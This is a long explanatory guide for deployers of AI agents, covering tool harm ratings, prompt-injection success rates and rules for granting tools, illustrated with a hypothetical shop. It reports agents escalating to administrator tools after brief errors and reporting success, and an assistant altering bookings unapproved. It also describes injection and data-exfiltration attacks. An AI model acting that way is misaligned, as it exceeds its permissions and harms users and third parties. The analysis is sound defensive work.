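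The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeded. The stronger tools worked on the first call. The researchers gave each agent five turns and counted how often it used a stronger tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one task, the user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error with a request to try again. The agent instead switched to an administrator's tool that forced the entry through without the university's checks, then reported success.

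Models chose stronger tools more often after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Most models were more willing to take administrator rights or skip a safety check than to extend an action to more people or systems.

Standard safety training did not reliably reduce the use of over-privileged tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, which sharply reduced their scores on a test of harmful behaviour. But their use of over-privileged tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Instructing other models to prefer the least privileged tool lowered the rate, but the effect weakened after tool failures. Training models specifically to avoid over-privileged tools worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

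These percentages don't predict how often agents would choose the stronger tools in a real deployment. In the simulation, the ordinary tools always failed once and the stronger ones never did, which pushes an agent towards the stronger ones. The study also covers only tasks that an ordinary tool could do, while real systems may lack such substitutes, and newer models may choose better. But the agents chose stronger tools than they needed even though the requests were honest, no attacker was involved, and the outage was brief.

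The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents select tools unreliably when descriptions are poor or misleading, and that they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A deployer should therefore rate any powerful tool available to an agent on the assumption that the agent will use it, even if a less harmful tool is also available.

### How harmless tools combine

Two tools with mild ratings can do serious damage together. In a simulated case from Lin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to share a customer list with a marketing agency and to check it for sensitive data. The agent reads the file, and the result contains a planted notice claiming that the system administrator requires the agent to email the contents to another address. Without protection, the agent emails the names, addresses and phone numbers to the attacker. The leak requires both tools, because the file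 reader cannot send anything and the email tool has no access to the customer list.

The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so a deployer cannot rely on imagining the likely ones. Checking every pair of tools is also slow. The simulated system from Lin and colleagues has 16 tools, which makes 120 pairs, not counting chains of three. It is quicker to mark each tool as a source if it can read anything private, and as an outlet if anything it does can reach an outsider. Any agent with a source and an outlet can leak whatever the source can read. Meta's Rule of Two limits agents based on much the same observation.

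Deployers are more likely to miss outlets than sources. Microsoft lists several ways for a secret to leave a coding agent, including a public comment, a run log that outsiders can read and a request to a website the attacker controls. A tool that fetches web pages is therefore an outlet, even though its purpose is to bring information in. The agent's reply is also an outlet if the person reading it may be hostile. A support agent open to the public can therefore leak data from any of its private sources through the chat window, even if the deployer removes every other tool.

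A combination of tools can also let a stranger change something that no single tool was supposed to let them change. Microsoft describes a bot that handled new issues on a copy of a well-known open-source documentation project, using tools to search the project, read its files and propose changes. An attacker opened an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature, and the bot responded by proposing a change that hid malicious code in a documentation page. If a maintainer or an automatic process had accepted the change, the code would have run in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions.

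Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test attacks before trying them elsewhere. The proposed change still needed someone to accept it, but a person with no right to change the project had got an account with that right to write and submit it. If accepted, the change would have harmed readers who had never used the bot.

### Rating harm to outsiders separately

A single rating tends to hide harm to outsiders. Suppose a company lets its agent run code on an isolated machine that holds no secrets and no customer data. A stranger who takes control of it can do little harm to the company. But if the machine can reach the internet, the stranger can use it to attack other people's computers, at the company's expense and from its network address. The tool should be rated low for harm to the deployer and high for harm to outsiders.

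Browsing tools vary in how much harm they could do. A tool that only fetches pages gives a stranger little that an ordinary browser would not, though many requests can burden a small site. If a tool can also fill in forms and click buttons, a stranger could use it to open fake accounts, post reviews or submit complaints in other people's names. The deployer should find out whether the tool can do more than fetch pages and whether it can reach any site or only a fixed list.

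The harm a messaging tool could do depends on how many people one call can reach, who chooses the recipients, who writes the text and the sender's reputation. Anyone can send a fraudulent email from a new address, but one from a known company's own address is more likely to get past spam filters and convince the reader. De Ceukelaire's tests of support agents relied on that advantage.

Security tools are the hardest to judge by intended use, because a program that looks for weaknesses in a computer system works the same way for the system's owner as for an attacker. A test becomes an intrusion when the system's owner hasn't permitted it, and an agent cannot tell whether a stranger who claims to own a system really does. A scanner that can examine only the deployer's own systems poses little danger to outsiders, but one that accepts any address deserves the highest rating, even if the company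 bought it for defence.

For all four kinds of tool, it helps to ask what the stranger could already do without the agent. A search engine or a spell-checker adds almost nothing to that. A tool adds more when it supplies something hard to get elsewhere, such as a trusted sender, a lot of free computing, or skill the stranger lacks.

### The shop's five tools

The online shop's engineers use three ratings for harm to the shop and its customers. "Low" means the worst possible call to the tool gives a stranger nothing they could not get without the agent. "Moderate" means it harms one person or costs a sum the shop can absorb. "Severe" means it harms many people at once. For harm to outsiders, the engineers use only "low" and "high" because they cannot know whom a stranger would target or how often.

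They also check the account each tool uses. The help search can open only published pages. The order lookup uses the shop's own login, which can open any order. Visitors do not log in, so nothing ties an order to the person asking. The query tool's database account can read every customer's record. The team had thought this tool was safe because the account cannot change anything.

| Tool | Worst single call | Can the shop undo it? | Who bears the loss | Harm to shop and customers | Harm to outsiders |
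|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help search | Shows a page that is already public | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Low | Low |
| Order lookup | Shows a stranger one customer's name, address and purchases | No | That customer | Moderate | Low |
| Refund | Pays out €200 that the shop does not owe | Sometimes | The shop | Moderate | Low |
| Email | Sends a fraudulent message from the shop's address to anyone | No | The recipient, and the shop's reputation | Moderate | High |
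| Database query | Exposes all 80,000 customer records | No | The customers | Severe | Low |

The database tool could do more harm than the refund tool, which the managers had worried about most before this exercise because it pays out money. A refund costs at most €200, so a hundred wrongful ones would cost at most €20,000. One database query can expose the records of every customer the shop has ever had. A single chat reply could not hold 80,000 records, so a visitor would have to collect them in parts, but the tool doesn't limit the total.

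The engineers then mark the order lookup and the database as sources, and the email tool and the chat reply as outlets. Removing the email tool would not stop data leaking from the database, since the visitor could still read it in the chat. Together, the database and the email tool could do more harm than either rating suggests, because a stranger could look up what each customer last bought, then email each of them a fake payment request about that purchase from the shop's real address.

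## Estimating how often attacks will succeed

A harm rating describes what happens after an attack succeeds. How often attacks succeed depends on how many attempts strangers make and how likely each attempt is to work. Published tests offer some guidance on the success rate, although their results depend heavily on the test setup. The number of attempts is harder to find, and a deployer mostly has to work it out from its own logs.

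### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. For example, testers might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains planted instructions to send a file elsewhere, then check whether the agent sent the file.

Testers count successes in different ways, and the choice can change the figure tenfold. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes two success rates for indirect injections against Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. The rate was 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts. The second figure is more relevant to a deployer whose agent faces persistent strangers. Some developers also report a per-scenario rate, which VentureBeat describes as the share of test environments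 in which at least one attempt worked.

### What raises or lowers the rate

Attacks on the same model can succeed at very different rates in different products. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

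Developers often add safeguards around the model, such as a filter that scans incoming text for attacks. In the screen test, safeguards lowered the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. They helped far more in a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, where VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time per attempt without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A deployer who sees a rate measured with safeguards in a developer's report should check that the version it is buying includes them, because they may belong to the developer's own browser product and be missing when another company builds on the bare model.

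Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single hostile messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or work up to it gradually. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate rose in the longer conversations from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell for Amazon's Nova models, so a deployer cannot predict one rate from the other. The tests included requests for hate speech and other forbidden content, so their results are only a rough guide to tool misuse. But a support chat is a long conversation, and testing only single messages would miss much of what its visitors can do.

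### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses a prepared list of attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker adjust the attack based on the agent's responses. Fixed tests are repeatable and take little effort to run, but they stop being useful once developers train models to resist the attacks on the list. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

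Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how large the difference can be in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to help with something its developer forbids). The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. The researchers tailored attacks to each one, using automated optimisation, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. As the title suggests, a defender has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can study it before choosing what to try.

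Some of those methods require access to a model's internals or a great many attempts, which an ordinary website visitor does not have. Later cases show the same gap with far less effort. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, recounts that a commissioned test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, and that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

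Collecting more attacks does not necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more injection attacks, and that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. A vendor that advertises thousands of blocked attacks should therefore be able to say how many were different.

### Figures for current models

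OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety test report released with the model in September, reports that indirect injections succeeded in 0.21% of queries, down from 3.77%. Direct injections succeeded 0.01% of the time. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injections, so Astra may be more vulnerable to attackers with a different style than these rates suggest.

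The earlier 3.77% is OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that it is not the probability of a breach in a real product. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. Comparing OpenAI's figure for Sol with Gray Swan's figure for a rival model would not show which model is safer.

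Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A good injection score would not reveal this weakness, which matters for a public support agent because a visitor can claim to be the account holder.

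The newest comparison across companies is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched at the end of 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on injections, that Anthropic's models were close behind, and that models with openly published weights did much worse. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure for one of these open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

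| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | Single attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Single attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, July 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, July 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
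| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, late 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | 94.3% |

The July and late 2026 rows may not be comparable, because Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of its benchmark. Small differences between the leading models mean little in any case, but the difference between 2% and 94% is real and should worry a deployer who picks an open model to save money or keep data in-house.

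Companies that sell security testing have an incentive to publish striking numbers. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

### What public competitions add

Public competitions let many people attack the same agents for prizes, which brings in more varied attacks than one laboratory is likely to think of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To score, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing, so an attack failed if the agent obeyed the text the attacker had planted but mentioned it in its answer.

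*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. An attack counted as a success only if the user would not have spotted it, which makes this test stricter than most. The results therefore leave out attacks that a user would have spotted too late to undo, such as an email the agent had already sent.

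CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse a Gray Swan competition and found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Anyone who deploys a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks that other people developed against stronger ones. A test made up of attacks that beat a weak model will make a strong model look more secure than it is.

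In a more recent Gray Swan challenge (November 2026), 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates are not for injections alone.

### From one attempt to a month of attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that strangers make n attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

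1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of successful attacks is n × p, where n is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each one succeeds. To estimate n for the online shop, the engineers read a random sample of 400 conversations from the previous month and find 20 in which the visitor tried to get the agent to ignore its instructions. That is 5%, which suggests about 500 attempts in the month's 10,000 conversations. Because the sample is small, the true number could easily be anywhere from 300 to 700. Most of these visitors wanted help with homework or a joke mocking the shop, but the engineers count them all because they cannot tell who will try to get a refund next.

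| Success rate per attempt | Hostile attempts a month | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 5% | 0.05 |

At 500 attempts a month, an agent that resists 99.5% of attacks will probably fail within the month. One that resists 99.9% has a better than even chance of getting through a given month, but over a year, with 6,000 attempts, its chance of at least one failure is above 99%. To keep the monthly chance near 5%, the agent would have to resist about 9,999 attempts in 10,000. An agent that resists 99.5% of attacks would be much safer in a company where only 20 employees could write to it and one of them attacked it each month. Its chance of failing at least once in a year would then be about 6%.

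### Why attempts are not independent

Real attempts are not independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from November 2025 in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the formula would have given about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets fail after a few attempts while others resist nearly all of them, so the 4.7% average is too low for the first kind and too high for the second.

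Suppose, as an extreme example, that one attack idea in 200 always works on the shop's agent and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is 0.5%. A visitor who picks one idea at random and repeats it 500 times has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. If 500 visitors each pick an idea at random, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 92%.

The formula is further off after the first success, because whoever finds a working attack will use it again and may pass it on. If someone finds it on the 200th attempt and everyone uses it for the remaining 300, the shop has 301 successes in the month instead of the expected 2.5. So for a public agent that many people attack, the formula gives a fair first estimate of whether somebody will get in, but it can badly underestimate how many attacks succeed afterwards. Most of the damage may depend on how quickly the shop notices the first success.

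An attack that works on one agent may also work on others. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan challenge carried over from one model to another. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a similar agent elsewhere and succeed against the shop's agent on the first try, with no earlier failed attempts in the shop's logs.

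A working attack can be reused, so some testers measure how much it costs to find one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research non-profit FAR.AI, puts the cost of a jailbreak that unlocks a whole category of dangerous requests at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same search found none after more than $14,200 of spending. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, so a skilled attacker might pay less. It tested only jailbreaks, but cost is also useful for thinking about injections, because someone might spend $300 to reach 80,000 customer records but would not spend it to reach a page of opening hours.

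### How often attackers try

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory, and it mainly concerns n, the number of attempts. In many of the best-known cases, researchers demonstrated a flaw, reported it and took nothing. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Researchers also made the Bunq, ForcedLeak and GitHub findings described earlier. When OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the biggest risk, Infosecurity Magazine noted that the number of incidents was limited.

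Real attempts include the instructions that Microsoft found on GitHub and HackerBot-Claw's attacks on live projects. In April 2026, Google published a study of injections on public web pages. Surveys of this kind can show how many injections there are and what they are meant to achieve, but not how many agents followed them.

Few thefts are known, even though the adaptive tests show that agents resist attacks poorly. Attacks may be rare, attackers may still find passwords and ordinary software flaws easier to exploit, or deployers may fail to notice thefts because a hijacked agent's logs can look like routine work. If few people are trying today, n is low, but it can rise within days once someone publishes a working method or automates it. A deployer that relies on a low n should at least count hostile conversations regularly, so that it notices when n changes.

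### Testing an agent channel by channel

Published attack success rates were measured on other people's agents. A deployer's own agent has different instructions, tools and sources of text, so the deployer has to test it before launch. The deployer can use the inventory of channels to list the places to attack from and the harm ratings to choose which outcomes to attempt.

Testing each channel separately matters because an average can hide a channel where attacks usually succeed. The LivePI benchmark tested injections through several channels on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists overall success rates between 10.7% and 29.6%. For messages in a group chat, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists 100% for all five models. Fifteen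 attempts is a small sample, but a deployer who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to worry about group chats in particular.

The shop's engineers test a copy of the agent with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. They put a unique code in each invented record so they can search the agent's replies and outgoing emails for leaked data. They judge whether an attack succeeded by what the tools did, since an agent can refuse in the chat after it has already made the tool call. They attack through each untrusted channel in turn, and in the chat they try both single messages and long conversations. Because a model may answer the same text differently each time, they repeat every attack ten times. In the second week, a tester who knows how the agent works rewrites the attacks that failed.

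| Channel | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Visitor's name | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Name, address and delivery note on an order | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Text in the customer database | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Memory of earlier chats | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| All channels | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

Attacks through the order details succeed more often than the overall rate of 0.5%. An attacker has to place an order to use that channel, which keeps the number of attempts down. Even so, at the success rate for order details, 20 hostile orders in a month would give a 56% chance of at least one success.

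The chat test found no successful attacks, but this is also less reassuring than it looks. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 600 attempts that limit is 0.5%, and at that rate there would be a 92% chance each month that at least one of the shop's 500 hostile visitors gets through. The test cannot rule out the first row of the earlier table. The 600 attempts were 60 different attacks repeated ten times each. If repeats of the same attack nearly always end the same way, the engineers have only about 60 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 5%.

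The same arithmetic applies to developers' results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 scenarios. This very good result is still compatible with failure in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

These limits hold only for attacks like the ones in the test. Even if every attack on a list fails, a person with a new idea may succeed, as Nasr and colleagues did against 12 defences. A result with no successful attacks also applies only to the version of the agent that the deployer tested. The shop's engineers therefore keep the five attacks that succeeded and run them again, along with new ones, whenever they change the model, the instructions or a tool.

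## Deciding whether to grant each tool

The shop's engineers now know what an attacker could do with each tool and roughly how often attacks on their agent succeed, but they still have to decide which tools to give the agent. Security specialists have proposed three short rules for deciding. All three forbid the most dangerous combinations, but they differ on tools that spend money or send messages, which are often the ones a deployer most wants.

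### The stranger test

The simplest rule is that an agent should have a permission only if the deployer would give it directly to the least trusted person who can influence the prompt. David C passes on a version of this rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In that version, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company that would not let a random outsider use its privileged tools should not give them to a model that reads outsiders' email.

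The deployer looks up the least trusted person in the inventory of channels and the worst use of the permission in the harm ratings. The test assumes that the attack works, so the attack success rate does not affect the answer. The answer therefore stays the same when a better model comes out, and a manager with no background in security can work it out.

Applying the test at the design stage would have exposed the danger behind the Instagram takeovers. According to The Decoder, the attackers disguised their location to appear near the account's owner, started a password reset and asked Meta's support assistant to change the email address on the account, all without having to log in. Nobody at Meta would have agreed to let any visitor to a support chat change the address on any account, whether the fault lay in the model or, as Meta maintains, in a separate piece of code. Willison (2026)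 thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and advises companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step.

If the answer for a tool is "no", a narrower version may still pass. For example, most websites let a stranger request a password reset link as long as it goes to the address already on file, because the stranger gains nothing from it. The Decoder recommends a check of this kind.

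Applied strictly, though, the test rules out much of what people want agents for. Customers contact a support desk for things they cannot do themselves, and an employee uses the company's authority to do them. An agent with only the customer's permissions could do little more than a web form. David C's advice allows for more powerful agents. He wants deployers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. A deployer who grants a tool that fails the test should therefore be able to explain why the worst case is tolerable.

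### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Even an image that loads from the attacker's site or a link that the user clicks can carry the data out.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data left by. Deployers who combine tools from several suppliers cannot count on such a fix, because no supplier is responsible for the combination. A single tool can also have all three properties. One GitHub connector could read public issues, which anyone can write. It could also open private projects and publish what it found there in a proposed change.

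Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three properties at once.

Visitors to a public support agent both supply untrusted text and read the replies, so the only property that can be removed is the agent's access to private data, or at least to data the visitor has no right to see.

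There are more options when an agent works for an employee. Willison thinks it is usually easiest to stop the agent from sending data out, because this reduces its usefulness least. In June 2026, he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests through fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. An injection can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and distort its answers, but it has fewer ways to send data to the attacker.

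Stopping an agent from sending out private data is harder than it sounds. Anthropic allowed Claude's web-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so a hostile page could not make Claude put private data into an address and visit it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. As Willison recounts, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. Before relying on a restriction like this, a deployer should have somebody try to get data past it.

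The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If the shop's agent had just the help search and the refund tool, it would pass because it would have no private data to steal, but it could still pay €200 to anyone who tricked it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule covers this case by adding changes of state, such as payments, edited files and new accounts. An agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things in a session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, Meta says it should not act autonomously and needs human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

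That leaves three permitted pairs, and Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each.

| Permitted pair | Meta's example | What the deployer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input, and private data or sensitive systems | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | Actions and communication: a person confirms every action, and the agent cannot open web addresses it made up |
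| Untrusted input, and changing state or communicating | A research assistant that browses any site and fills in forms | Private data: the browser is isolated and holds none of the user's logins |
| Private data or sensitive systems, and changing state or communicating | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Untrusted input: software filters everything the agent reads by its author |

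The travel assistant shows how the rule works. It reads web pages that anyone could have written, and it has the private details it needs to make a booking. A hostile page might contain instructions to pay a deposit to a fraudster, so a person has to confirm every reservation and payment. The page might also contain instructions to open a web address that includes the user's details, which would send them to the site's owner, so the assistant can open only addresses that come from trusted sources. The rule therefore lets the agent use the third property, but only under supervision.

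In Meta's example, the user is honest and the threat comes from hostile web pages, so it makes sense to ask the user for confirmation. At the shop, the visitor may be the attacker, and someone trying to cheat the shop out of a refund will confirm it. For a public agent, confirmation therefore has to come from the deployer's staff or from a check in ordinary software.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

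Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to one of the pairs of properties it allows. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. Willison pointed out that an agent with these two properties can do harm without access to private data or sensitive systems, and that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

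Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without access to such systems may change things and communicate freely, but only somewhere like an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

This reply answers much of the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what the deployer counts as sensitive. A payment system plainly qualifies, so an agent that chats with strangers and pays refunds has all three properties. The shop's email system is less clear, because it gives the agent no private data to read and a fraudulent message to a stranger doesn't affect the user's security. A deployer could reasonably conclude that an agent with only an email tool satisfies the rule, even though it could send fraudulent messages to anyone in the shop's name. The stranger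 test clearly rules out the email tool, because no company would let an unknown visitor email anyone they liked from its address.

Meta says that the rule does not protect against spam, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a hijacked agent may still give users false information. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

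In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of the same actions. The company was promoting that checker, and shop employees who approve payments may take more care than testers who approve commands all day. Still, a deployer should not assume that requiring human approval makes an agent with all three properties safe.

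Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while there is no reliable defence against prompt injection. It is most useful for quickly finding agents that need a closer look. An agent that passes may still endanger people outside the company, and a deployer may be able to tolerate the worst that could happen with an agent that fails.

### How strict to be

The May 2026 guidance from six national cyber agencies takes the strictest position. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It adds that a repetitive task may not need an agent, because simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

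In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice after an incident at a gym. A user's AI assistant had changed a booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Nobody had attacked the assistant, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented this.

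The rest of the May guidance is less strict than its headline advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones. An agent limited to low-risk tasks would hardly need these precautions. They also advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that some will go further. The headline advice makes most sense as a default that anyone departing from it has to justify.

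In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and act on it, which requires all three dangerous properties. He says pilot projects fail when their designers restrict the agent until it is useless. He prefers to assume that attackers will take control of the model and to contain the damage with measures outside it, such as isolating the agent, keeping passwords away from it and filtering what it sends. People would approve rare and irreversible actions, while safe and frequent ones would go through automatically.

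McKerchar gives no figures for the failed pilots, and Sophos sells some of the kinds of product he recommends. But his description of what customers want is plausible, and companies get no protection from a ban they ignore. He also admits that an isolated agent can still leak secrets if it legitimately holds them and has internet access. His argument therefore supports giving an agent powerful tools when something outside the model can limit the damage, but it gives much less support for letting a public agent read every customer's record.

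Models have become much harder to hijack, which is another argument for leniency. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison finds this impressive but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

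The arithmetic supports him. Even if all 6,000 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.05%. At that rate, with 500 hostile attempts a month, the shop would have a 22% chance of at least one successful attempt in a month and 95% in a year. A company can accept that risk if a success costs it €200, but not if one success could expose every customer.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the deployer can cap the loss and pay for it. If so, McKerchar's approach is reasonable and the agencies' advice costs more than it saves. The deployer should follow the agencies if the harm has no limit, cannot be undone or falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

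### The shop's decision

The engineers apply all three rules to each tool. They assume that the agent always reads untrusted text and that its replies may go to an attacker.

| Tool | Stranger test | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help search | Passes | Passes | Passes | Grant |
| Order lookup | Fails | Fails | Fails | Grant a version that returns only status and price |
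| Refund | Fails | Passes | Fails | Grant with a cap of €1,000 a day |
| Email | Fails | Passes | Unclear | Withhold |
| Database query | Fails | Fails | Fails | Withhold |

The refund tool is the closest call. At the expected 2.5 successful attacks a month, wrongful refunds would cost the shop at most €500 a month. The agent would handle about 12 genuine refunds a day. Each takes staff ten minutes, so at €30 an hour the agent would save about €1,800 a month, which makes the tool worth having on these figures.

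A limit on each refund doesn't stop people from repeating an attack. In the earlier example, visitors shared a working attack and succeeded 301 times in a month, which would cost the shop €60,200 at €200 each. Somebody who automated the attack could take far more. The shop therefore needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each one.

Google's published approach to agent security includes a similar limit. Its example policy, quoted by Willison (2025) in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Ordinary software enforces the policy. A per-purchase limit alone would not stop an attacker from making a hundred purchases of $99.

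The shop's payment software adds up everything the agent refunds in a day, across all conversations. Once the total reaches €1,000, the software rejects further refunds and passes the requests to staff. This limits the agent's refunds to €30,000 in 30 days, however many attacks succeed. Genuine refunds come to about €480 on an ordinary day, so customers will rarely notice the limit. An attacker could use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting for an employee, but the shop can accept that.

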